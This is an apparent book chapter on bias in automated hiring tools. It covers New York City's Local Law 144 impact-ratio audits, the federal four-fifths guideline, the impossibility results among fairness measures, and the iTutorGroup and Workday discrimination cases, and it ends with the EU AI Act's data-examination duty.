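Telling a screener to be unbiased does not give it a definite goal until someone says what an unbiased screener would do. New York City's Local Law 144 of 2021, which the city has enforced since July 2023, requires employers to publish one possible measure of bias. The New York City Public Advocate's *Artificially Inevitable* (2026) calls the law the first of its kind in the nation.

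### What employers have to publish

The law covers employers and employment agencies that use an "automated employment decision tool" to screen people for jobs or promotions in the city. Such a tool produces a score, classification or recommendation that substantially assists or replaces human judgement. Under the city's rules, a tool meets this test only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. The law therefore does not cover a firm whose recruiters treat the score as one of several equal factors.

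A covered employer may use a tool only if an independent auditor has examined it within the past year. The employer must also post a summary of the results on its website and notify candidates at least ten business days before using the tool on them.

The auditor calculates an impact ratio for each sex, each racial or ethnic group, and each combination of the two. If the tool picks people, the formula is:

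impact ratio = a group's selection rate / the selection rate of the group selected most often

If the tool gives scores, the auditor replaces each group's selection rate with the share of the group that scores above the median for the whole dataset. This can hide a gap among the highest scorers. If 100 people apply from each of two groups, and 52 from group A and 48 from group B score above the median, the published ratio of B's rate to A's is 48/52, or 0.92. But if the employer interviews only the ten highest scorers, and nine of them come from A, the ratio of interview rates is 1/9, or 0.11.

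The law sets no passing score, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.3 and keep using the tool without breaking Local Law 144, though it may still be liable under other anti-discrimination laws. The law's effect therefore depends on what applicants, journalists and lawyers do with the numbers. *Hiring Fairly in the Age of Algorithms* (Costa, Cheung and Langenkamp, 2020) had proposed mandatory public reports on hiring software so that civil society groups could hold employers to account.

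### The federal four-fifths guideline

Many people judge an impact ratio against 0.8, a threshold from separate federal guidelines. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces federal law on job discrimination, and three other federal agencies adopted these *Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures* in 1978. *Fairness in AI-Driven Recruitment* (Mujtaba and Mahapatra, 2024) illustrates the threshold with an employer that hires 48 of 80 White applicants and 12 of 40 Black applicants. The rates are 60% and 30%, so the ratio is 0.5.

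A protected group's rate below four-fifths of the highest rate generally counts as evidence of adverse impact, according to National Law Review's *EEOC Sends OIRA Final Rule Rescinding Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures* (2026). The employer can still defend the procedure by showing that it is job-related and consistent with business necessity. Mujtaba and Mahapatra's statement that the group's rate "must be" at least four-fifths of the highest rate is therefore too strong.

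The ratio is also unreliable when numbers are small. If 100 people apply from each of two groups and everyone has the same 10% chance of selection, the ratio will fall below 0.8 by chance more than half the time. An audit that compares a dozen combinations of race and sex with whichever group has the highest selection rate will produce even more low ratios by chance.

The guideline may not last much longer. In June 2026 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (2026), which advises the executive branch, concluded that the Uniform Guidelines "embrace an unconstitutional reading" of Title VII, the main federal statute on job discrimination. The federal personnel office and the Labor Department have since dropped the guidelines from their regulations. The EEOC's version applies to private employers. On 16 October the agency sent the White House a final rule for review that would withdraw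 the interpretive parts of that version. It had planned for the change to take effect in January 2027. The EEOC does not appear to have published the final rule by early December 2026, so the guideline still applied to private employers then.

Withdrawing it would not repeal Title VII or change New York's formula. But National Law Review notes that the EEOC also wants to end federal requirements to record applicants' race and sex. Nobody can compute an impact ratio without such records, and St George's had the same problem.

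### A screener that makes no errors

Suppose groups A and B each have 100 applicants, of whom 50 in A and 30 in B are qualified. A screener that makes no errors selects exactly those people. Its selection rates are 50% and 30%, so its impact ratio is 0.6, well below four-fifths.

To reach 0.8 without changing the selections from A, the employer must select 40 people from B, and the extra ten will all be unqualified. Or it can keep the 30 from B and reject 13 qualified people from A, which gives 30/37, or 0.81. Rejecting only 12 gives 30/38, or 0.79. Mixing the two approaches still produces at least ten errors.

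Before the employer changed it, this screener was unbiased if "unbiased" means that equally qualified people get the same result whatever their group, but biased if it means that groups have similar chances of selection. Under the second definition, the extra errors result from correcting the bias. More data and better training cannot determine which definition to use, because the screener already predicts perfectly.

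### Fairness measures that cannot hold together

Even measures of fairness that take qualifications into account conflict with each other when a screener makes mistakes, as every real screener does. Two papers proved this at about the same time, both prompted by scores that predict whether criminal defendants will reoffend.

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, consider scores that estimate a probability. They look at three conditions:

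- The scores are calibrated within each group, so that among people with a score of 0.7, 70% are qualified.
- Qualified people have the same average score in both groups.
- Unqualified people have the same average score in both groups.

All three can hold only if the groups have the same share of qualified people or if the scores predict perfectly. To see why, let *x* be the average score of qualified people and *y* the average score of unqualified people, with each average the same in both groups. Calibration implies that the scores in a group add up to the number of qualified people in it. In the example above, this gives 50*x* + 50*y* = 50 for group A and 30*x* + 70*y* = 30 for group B. The only solution is *x* = 1 and *y* = 0, so every qualified person scores 1 and every unqualified person scores 0.

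Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, proves a similar result for yes-or-no decisions. Let *p* be the share of a group that is qualified, PPV the share of selected people who are qualified, FNR the share of qualified people whom the screener rejects, and FPR the share of unqualified people whom it accepts. Then:

FPR = *p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

If *p* differs between two groups and the screener is imperfect, it cannot have the same PPV, FNR and FPR in both. (The result leaves aside useless screeners that select nobody qualified.)

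Suppose a screener accepts 80% of the qualified people in each group, and 80% of the people it selects from each group are qualified. From A it selects 40 qualified and 10 unqualified people, and from B 24 and 6. It therefore accepts 10 of the 50 unqualified people in A, or 20%, but only 6 of the 70 in B, or about 9%. A critic could correctly point out this gap and call it unfair to B, and the employer could correctly reply that a selected candidate is equally likely to be qualified whichever group they come from.

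The impact ratio here is again 30/50, or 0.6. A group's selection rate equals *p* × (1 − FNR)/PPV, so when FNR and PPV match across groups, the impact ratio equals the ratio of their shares of qualified people. To meet the four-fifths guideline here, the screener would have to select qualified people at different rates in the two groups, or be right less often about the people it selects from one group.

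### Whether the recorded gap is real

This arithmetic assumes that 50 people in A and 30 in B really are qualified. An employer has only its records, which may be wrong.

Friedler, Scheidegger and Venkatasubramanian (2016), in *On the (im)possibility of fairness*, separate the qualities a decision-maker cares about from the measurements it has of them. They describe two assumptions about how the two are related. Under "what you see is what you get", the measurements are roughly accurate, so the right policy is to treat people with similar records alike. Under "we're all equal", the groups do not differ in the underlying qualities, so a gap in the records is an error of measurement and the right policy is to equalise results between groups. Each policy can be unfair if the other assumption is true. (This is stronger than Favier and colleagues' assumption of the same name, and closer to what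 they called statistical parity.)

If B really has 50 qualified people but the employer's test misses 20 of them, the supposedly perfect screener rejects 20 good applicants, and its impact ratio of 0.6 is a sign of a real fault. Raising B's selections to 40 would help, but how much depends on whom the employer adds. If it picks ten people at random from the 70 in B who failed the test, only about three will be qualified, while a better test could find all 20 who were missed.

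Fabris and colleagues give reasons to take this possibility seriously. They report that errors in hiring data are more severe for some protected groups than for others, most critically in the variables that measure employability. One source is supervisors' stereotypes about competence. Another is that minority employees often have fewer personal ties to managers, which can lower their ratings when such ties count. But they also describe segregation between industries, which leaves some groups with less relevant experience, and that difference can appear even in accurate records.

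So a gap can be real and also result from earlier unfairness. Better measurement won't remove such a gap, and the employer has to decide whether its hiring should compensate for that unfairness. Like Ted's reweighing, this is a choice about goals. An impact ratio close to 1 is desirable in itself only to someone who assumes equal rates or wants similar results even if the rates differ.

### Screeners that fail every measure

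An employer doesn't always have to resolve this before acting, because many screeners are bad by every measure. Both screeners in the table select 30 qualified and 20 unqualified people from A. The first selects 9 qualified and 11 unqualified people from B, and the second selects 18 qualified and 12 unqualified.

| Measure | First screener | Second screener |
|---|---|---|
| Impact ratio | 0.40 | 0.60 |
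| Qualified people accepted (A, B) | 60%, 30% | 60%, 60% |
| Selected people who are qualified (A, B) | 60%, 45% | 60%, 60% |
| Unqualified people accepted (A, B) | 40%, 16% | 40%, 17% |

The second screener narrows every gap and finds more qualified people, so supporters of any of these measures should prefer it. The impossibility results limit only how far such improvements can go, so they are no excuse for using a screener that is far from that limit.

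Some tests, such as submitting the same résumé under two names, avoid the dispute because they don't require knowing how many qualified people each group contains. The penalty for non-European names at St George's was wrong under either of Friedler and colleagues' assumptions. But this reply doesn't cover every case. Once the employer has the second screener, it has to choose, because raising the impact ratio to 0.8 without a more accurate model means selecting different shares of each group's qualified people or being right less often about those it selects from B.

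### When vendors build the guideline into a model

Companies that sell hiring software have often made this choice for employers. *Mitigating Bias in Algorithmic Hiring* (Raghavan, Barocas and colleagues, 2020) studied what 18 vendors of job assessments said publicly about their products. Several tested their models against the four-fifths guideline before clients used them. If a model failed, the vendor could remove the inputs that contributed most to the gap and retrain, or look for another model that predicted nearly as well and passed.

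In effect, the vendor looks for the most accurate model whose impact ratio is at least 0.8. This is a form of constrained training. The four-fifths constraint compares groups' selection rates among all applicants, regardless of their labels, whereas equal opportunity compares them only among applicants whose labels are positive.

It also gives the vendor a reason to stop at exactly 0.8. In the error-free example, the most accurate permitted model selects exactly 40 people from B. Federal agencies intended 0.8 as a rough signal that a procedure deserved a closer look. A vendor that trains a model to meet that threshold removes the signal but may not fix the cause of the disparity.

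Raghavan and colleagues warn that equal selection rates can conceal an assessment that works less well for some groups. Suppose a tool selects 40 of the 50 qualified people in A and picks 40 people from B at random. Its impact ratio is 1, but everyone it selected from A is qualified, compared with about 12 of the 40 from B. The 18 or so qualified people it missed in B fare worse than they would under the error-free screener, and managers may conclude from the roughly 28 unqualified people it selected that people from B do poor work. An auditor following New York's formula would find nothing wrong, because the formula doesn't take into account who was qualified.

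### How the law has worked

*Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024) reports that 155 students checked 391 employers and found only 18 audit reports and 13 of the required notices. The other employers may not have broken the law. Each employer decides whether the law covers its tool, and an outsider cannot tell an exempt firm from one that is ignoring the rules. Nearly all the published audits reported ratios above 0.8. The tools may have performed that well, or employers with lower ratios may have decided that the law did not apply to them.

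A published ratio may also reflect other firms' applicants, because the city lets an auditor pool data from several employers that use the same tool. Suppose one employer selects 30 of 100 applicants from group A and 15 of 100 from group B, and another does the reverse. The ratio is 0.5 at each firm, though a different group is disadvantaged at each. The pooled ratio is 1, because 45 of 200 applicants are selected from each group.

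The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller called that enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The department had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the comptroller's auditors found at least 17 potential cases among the same companies. Timko and Schmidt, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, add that the department took in complaints inconsistently and did little enforcement on its own initiative. The department agreed to adopt most of the comptroller's recommendations.

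Enforcement may be getting stricter. Sam Levine became the department's commissioner in early 2026, and the city has given it more money, staff and technical capacity. *Don’t Try This In New York City* (2026), a client alert from the law firm WilmerHale, lists algorithmic decisions among his early priorities and advises companies to inventory their automated hiring tools. But much of the alert concerns prices and subscriptions, so it is weak evidence about hiring. Stricter enforcement should produce more audits, but it would not make the impact ratio a better measure of whether a tool finds qualified people.

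The error-free screener's stated goal was to select qualified applicants. An employer that wanted only that has nothing to fix, but one that also wanted similar selection rates gave the screener an incomplete goal. Adding the four-fifths constraint changes the goal, even if a vendor describes it as removing bias from the model. If the test had instead missed 20 qualified applicants from B, the employer could keep its goal and fix the data with a better test.

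## Written rules, learned bias and the law: iTutorGroup and Workday

New York's formula gives the same impact ratio whether someone programmed a screener to reject a group or the screener learned to do so from old records. The cause does matter under federal job discrimination law, but the main issue is whether anyone meant to treat people differently, which is separate from whether the goal or its implementation was at fault.

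### An age limit in the software

iTutorGroup, a set of three connected companies, hired thousands of tutors a year in the United States to teach English online to students in China. In a lawsuit filed in May 2022, the EEOC (2022) accused it of programming its recruitment software to reject older applicants automatically, and said that more than 200 people had lost out. According to HR Dive, the complaint put the cut-offs at 55 for women and 60 for men. One applicant gave her real birth date and got an immediate rejection. About a day later she sent the same information with a more recent birth date, and the company offered her an interview.

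The EEOC (2023) announced that iTutorGroup would pay $365,000 to settle the case, or less than $1,825 per person if divided equally. The company denied the allegations. It had already stopped hiring tutors in the United States, but according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, the settlement would apply if it started again. The company could not then ask applicants for their date of birth before making an offer, or screen them by age in any other way.

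If the EEOC was right, someone wanted to exclude older tutors and wrote a rule that did so, and the software followed it as intended. In that case the software, like the program at St George's, was directly aligned but socially misaligned. Withholding applicants' birth dates would completely disable such a rule, but a learned screener could still estimate age from a graduation year.

Lawyers disagree about whether this was an AI case. Bloomberg Government's *EEOC Settles First-of-Its-Kind AI Bias in Hiring Lawsuit* (2023) calls it the EEOC's first lawsuit over AI discrimination in hiring. Seyfarth Shaw's *EEOC-Initiated Litigation* (2026) states that the agency had never itself brought a case over an employer's use of AI. Seyfarth Shaw's description seems more accurate, since comparing an age with a number requires no machine learning.

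### Intent and effect

American law recognises two main kinds of discrimination claim. Disparate treatment means treating people differently because of a protected trait, such as race or age, and the plaintiff has to show intent. Disparate impact means using a neutral practice that burdens a protected group more than others, and the plaintiff has to identify the practice and show that it caused a significant disparity. The employer can then defend the practice as a business necessity or, in an age case, as based on a reasonable factor other than age.

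It is tempting to pair disparate treatment with specification failure, because both involve a bad goal, and disparate impact with implementation failure, because both involve a bad result that nobody wanted. The pairing doesn't hold up:

| What the employer does | Failure, judged by the employer's own aim | Likely claim |
|---|---|---|
| Writes an age limit because it wants younger staff | None | Disparate treatment |
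| Predicts who will stay a year, when bad shifts have driven one group out | Specification | Disparate impact |
| Uses a fair label but has too few records of older workers | Implementation | Disparate impact |
| Wants age ignored, but an engineer leaves birth dates in the model's inputs | Implementation | Probably disparate treatment |

A badly chosen label is a specification failure, but an employer rarely chooses one in order to hurt a group. Showing that the employer discovered the harm and kept the label would not be enough to prove disparate treatment, because federal courts require more than awareness of a policy's consequences. The employer must have chosen or kept the label at least partly because it would harm the group.

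In the last row, the employer meant well, but its screener gives different scores to people who differ only in age. A plaintiff could argue that a rule that openly uses age is disparate treatment, whatever its author intended. The employer would reply that it never decided to use age.

Kleinberg and colleagues argue that algorithms should make such disputes easier to settle. A recruiter may lie about his reasons or not know them, but a court can examine the outcome a screener was trained to predict, and can rerun the screener with one feature changed. This works only if the company has kept the training data and other records, so Kleinberg and colleagues want the law to require companies to keep them. They leave open whether a poor choice of outcome should itself matter legally.

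### More than 100 rejections

Derek Mobley is a Black man over 40 with anxiety and depression. He has a finance degree from Morehouse College, a historically Black college. In 2023 he sued Workday, whose software employers use to collect and screen applications. The *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2024) summarises his allegations. Since 2017 he had applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's platform, and every application had failed. One was for a role much like the one he was already doing as a contractor for the same employer. Another was rejected at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied.

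Mobley alleges that Workday's tools learned from biased data. According to his complaint, one feature learned only from a company's existing employees, and it recommended members of a protected group less often if it detected that the employer disfavoured them. These are different faults. Learning only from existing employees could be an implementation failure, if the aim is to find good workers and the records leave out other kinds of people. Copying an employer's preferences is a specification failure, unless the employer wants the tool to copy its prejudices. Mobley did not have to choose between the two, because Judge Rita Lin accepted the use of algorithmic screening tools as the practice he was challenging. She let his disparate-impact claims go ahead in July 2024.

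She dismissed his claims of intentional discrimination because he had alleged no facts suggesting that Workday wanted its tools to discriminate. He may ask to restore the claims if evidence of intent emerges.

At that stage Lin had to assume that Mobley's factual allegations were true and decide only whether they made his claims plausible. His record of rejections is weaker as proof of discrimination. If a qualified applicant has a 5% chance of passing the first screening each time, the chance of failing 100 times in a row is about 0.6%. Among a million such applicants who each sent 100 applications, about 6,000 would be rejected every time without any discrimination. Lin also counted the story of Amazon's abandoned tool in Mobley's favour, though it isn't evidence of how Workday's tools work.

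Workday denies the allegations. Infobae's *Demandan a Workday por presunta discriminación de su software de IA* (2026) reports Workday's position that its technology considers only job qualifications, not traits such as race or age, and that the company tests its products for bias. Considering only qualifications would be a good defense against a claim of disparate treatment, but not against a claim of disparate impact, which concerns practices that are neutral on their face.

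### When software acts for an employer

Workday's main early defence was that it sells software and is not an employer. But the federal statutes also cover an employer's agents, and Lin held that a vendor can be an agent if employers delegate a traditional function to it, such as rejecting applicants. She found that Mobley had plausibly alleged that Workday's customers did this. She rejected his alternative theory that Workday was an employment agency, because he had found the jobs himself.

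Lin contrasted Workday with the maker of a spreadsheet program. If an employer uses a spreadsheet to sort applicants by birth date and remove everyone over 40, the program's maker takes no part in the decision. Workday's software allegedly did more than apply criteria set by employers. The difference between a written rule and a learned one therefore matters in law mainly for deciding who is responsible. If iTutorGroup had applied its alleged age limit with another company's spreadsheet program, only iTutorGroup would have been liable.

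She also asked Workday's lawyers about a vendor that knowingly sells a tool that screens out graduates of historically Black colleges, without telling the employers who buy it. The lawyers agreed that an employer would have to know about the screening to be liable for intentional discrimination. Without agent liability, then, nobody would be liable for it. The tool does what the vendor intended but fails an employer who wanted the best applicants, so whether the goal was "wrong" depends on whose goal one means. The court would also have to ask whose intent mattered.

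### The age claims in 2025 and 2026

The *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2025) let Mobley invite others to join his age claim. The collective covers people aged 40 and over who have applied through Workday since 24 September 2020 and were "denied employment recommendations". Applicants meet that last condition if Workday's AI scored, sorted, ranked or screened them, the result was not a recommendation to hire, and either the employer received the result or Workday rejected them automatically.

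Workday had objected that it makes no recommendations. Lin pointed out that Workday's website advertised them, and that one feature, Candidate Skills Match, compares an applicant's skills with a job posting and reports the match to the employer as "strong", "good", "fair" or "low". Workday had also warned that the group might include hundreds of millions of people, since employers using its software had rejected 1.1 billion applications. Lin replied that the scale of the alleged discrimination was no reason to keep people from hearing about the case.

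She treated the effect on people over 40 as one question for the whole group. Workday could still argue that any gap came from employers' preferences rather than its own algorithms, but she thought evidence common to the whole group could address that too. The source of the bias could matter a great deal here, because Workday would be responsible for any bias its tool added, while a tool that faithfully applied each employer's criteria would be more like the spreadsheet.

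More than 15,000 people have joined the lawsuit against Workday. In September 2026, the plaintiffs asked for class status covering race, sex, age and disability (Hoff, 2026, *Workers Look To Lock In Sweeping Workday AI Bias Class*). They argue that Workday's tools rely on past hiring data and apply the same screening logic across employers (Duane Morris, *The Class Action Weekly Wire*).

Workday opposed this on 10 November and asked Lin to break up the age group as well. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises both filings. Workday says two companies built the three features in dispute and trained them on different data, and that each customer decides whether to switch them on. It argues there is no evidence that its AI ever scored most of the 15,000. The plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age, which was missing from the data they had obtained,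 and gave no opinion on causation.

The missing ages are a serious gap in an age discrimination case, although they may reflect incomplete records rather than a weak claim. In 2025, Lin had suggested using graduation years to estimate age when the parties looked for people to notify.

Workday also argues, less convincingly, that the plaintiffs describe the same outcomes, rejection or silence, at 112 employers that had enabled a disputed feature and at nearly 500 that had not. Most applications fail anyway, so an applicant could see the same outcomes at both kinds of employer even if the feature halved their chance of an interview. Suppose it cut an older applicant's chance from 3% to 1.5%. Someone who sent 20 applications to each kind of employer would have a 54% chance of getting no interviews from those without the feature and a 74% chance from those with it. A useful comparison would need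 interview rates for a large number of older and younger applicants.

Lin will hear both motions on 9 March 2027. If she breaks up the age group, Workday wants her to dismiss the claims of those who joined it, while leaving them free to sue individually. No court has yet decided whether any of Workday's tools discriminates.

### Correcting a model by race

An employer that finds a disparity before anyone sues may want to repair its screener, but a repair that uses race risks a disparate-treatment claim from applicants it disadvantages. The leading case is the Supreme Court's 2009 decision in *Ricci v. DeStefano*. New Haven had given firefighters exams for promotion. On the lieutenant exam, 25 of 43 White candidates passed (58%), compared with 6 of 19 Black candidates (32%) and 3 of 15 Hispanic candidates (20%). The city threw out the results because it feared a disparate-impact suit, and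 firefighters who had done well sued.

The Court ruled for them 5–4. It held that the city had acted because of race, which an employer may do in this situation only with a "strong basis in evidence" that it would otherwise be liable for disparate impact. The gap in pass rates was not enough without strong evidence that the exams were not job-related, or that the city had refused an equally good alternative with less effect on minority candidates.

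When Ted reweighed his records, the evidence similarly determined whether he was correcting a mistake or adopting a new goal.

Whether an employer can lawfully correct a biased machine-learning model probably depends on when and how it makes the correction. Setting a lower cut-off for one race after scoring applicants is the riskiest option, since a 1991 amendment to Title VII forbids different cut-offs by race on employment tests. Reweighing old records before anyone applies is easier to defend. In *Ricci*, the majority said that employers may consider how to design a test that gives everyone a fair opportunity before they give it. No applicant has a result yet for the employer to take away, and the finished model need not use anyone's race. A critic could still object that the engineers chose the weights because of race and that some applicants will lose interviews as a result. Kleinberg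 and colleagues' proposal to let a model adjust biased recommendation letters by race is harder to defend, because the finished model would use each applicant's race. They concede that its legality is not entirely clear.

In *Don't let Ricci v. DeStefano Hold You Back*, Salem, Desai and Gupta (2022) argue that some corrections are lawful. They describe a "hiring paradox" in which acting and not acting both carry legal risk. The Labor Department questioned Microsoft's plan to increase the number of Black managers, and around the same time announced a $3 million settlement with the company over hiring disparities affecting Asian applicants.

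Salem and colleagues build their solution on banding, the established practice of treating scores as equal if the difference is too small to mean much. They extend this to scores whose errors differ between groups. In their example, Adam and John are White men who scored 90% and 83%, and Tia is a Latina who scored 85%. If the evaluation is consistent within each group but not between groups, Adam ranks above John, but nobody can say with confidence whether he ranks above Tia. The method therefore leaves some pairs of candidates unranked instead of adding points to Tia's score. It still needs an estimate of how the errors differ between groups, and Salem and colleagues admit that the simplest version, which assumes the same bias for everyone in a group, is too coarse. An employer that used group membership to estimate these errors could still face a challenge under *Ricci*.

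### Less federal enforcement

On 23 April 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14281. Chang (2026) quotes the order's stated policy of eliminating disparate-impact liability "in all contexts" and notes that it directs agencies to give low priority to enforcing disparate-impact rules, expressly including those under Title VII. The EEOC's move to withdraw the four-fifths guideline fits this policy.

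The order does not prevent the EEOC from suing over an alleged age limit like iTutorGroup's, because that is disparate treatment. It mainly affects claims about learned bias, which few plaintiffs can trace to anyone's intent. The agency had filed a brief supporting Mobley, and future plaintiffs in his position are unlikely to get the same help.

Congress wrote disparate impact into Title VII in 1991, and a president cannot repeal a statute. Private plaintiffs can therefore still sue, as Mobley's case shows, but they have to pay for lawyers, experts and access to data themselves. Many applicants also don't know that an employer used AI to screen them.

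The law on age is less settled. Two federal appeals courts have held that job applicants, unlike employees, cannot bring disparate-impact claims under the federal age statute. Workday made the same argument in January 2026, saying that the contrary case law relied on a rule of deference to agencies that the Supreme Court has since abandoned. Lin ruled against it, and Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* reports that in July she refused to let the company appeal immediately. If a higher court agrees with Workday, the federal age claims of all 15,000 people could fail regardless of the evidence about its software.

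State law may then matter more. *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion* (Maatman, Brown and Underwood) describes a June 2026 ruling that let the plaintiffs sue under California's employment law. The claims can proceed even for applicants who live in other states, because Workday allegedly designs and runs its tools from its California headquarters. Under that law, a vendor is directly liable for its own part in screening people, whether or not its customers are liable. Illinois has gone further by amending its human rights law, which since January 2026 has forbidden employers to use AI that has a discriminatory effect or to use zip codes as a proxy for protected groups.

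### Europe's duty to examine the data

American plaintiffs usually sue after a screener has turned people away, whereas the European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, will require developers to look for bias beforehand. The Act classes software for filtering job applications and evaluating candidates as high-risk. Article 10 requires developers of high-risk systems trained on data to examine that data for biases likely to lead to unlawful discrimination, and to take appropriate measures against any they find. The data must also be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, free of errors.

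This duty concerns implementation and requires no proof of intent or of an injured applicant. It also bears on the choice of target, because developers have to state their assumptions about what the data are supposed to measure and represent. A developer that used past hiring as its measure of merit would have to say so, although the article doesn't specify which label to use instead. As adopted, the article also allowed developers, under strict conditions, to process sensitive data such as ethnicity to detect and correct bias. An American employer has no comparable permission and has to work out what *Ricci* allows.

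Article 10 would probably not apply to iTutorGroup's alleged rule. The Act's preamble excludes systems that only follow rules written entirely by people, and such a rule has no training data to examine. Europe's ordinary laws against age discrimination would cover the rule.

The duty was originally set to apply to hiring tools from 2 August 2026. According to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amending law that took effect in July postponed the high-risk rules, and those for hiring tools now start on 2 December 2027.

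If the EEOC's account of iTutorGroup is right, the company wrote down the goal it wanted, though the law forbade it. The settlement banned screening by age, so the goal had to change, and there was no training to repair. In the Workday case, the public record doesn't establish what the disputed features learned to predict, so it isn't yet clear whether their goal was the one employers wanted. Employers presumably want qualified applicants, and a tool that measured the skills a job needs would come close to that goal, while one that learned to copy their past choices would not. No court has yet ordered a repair.
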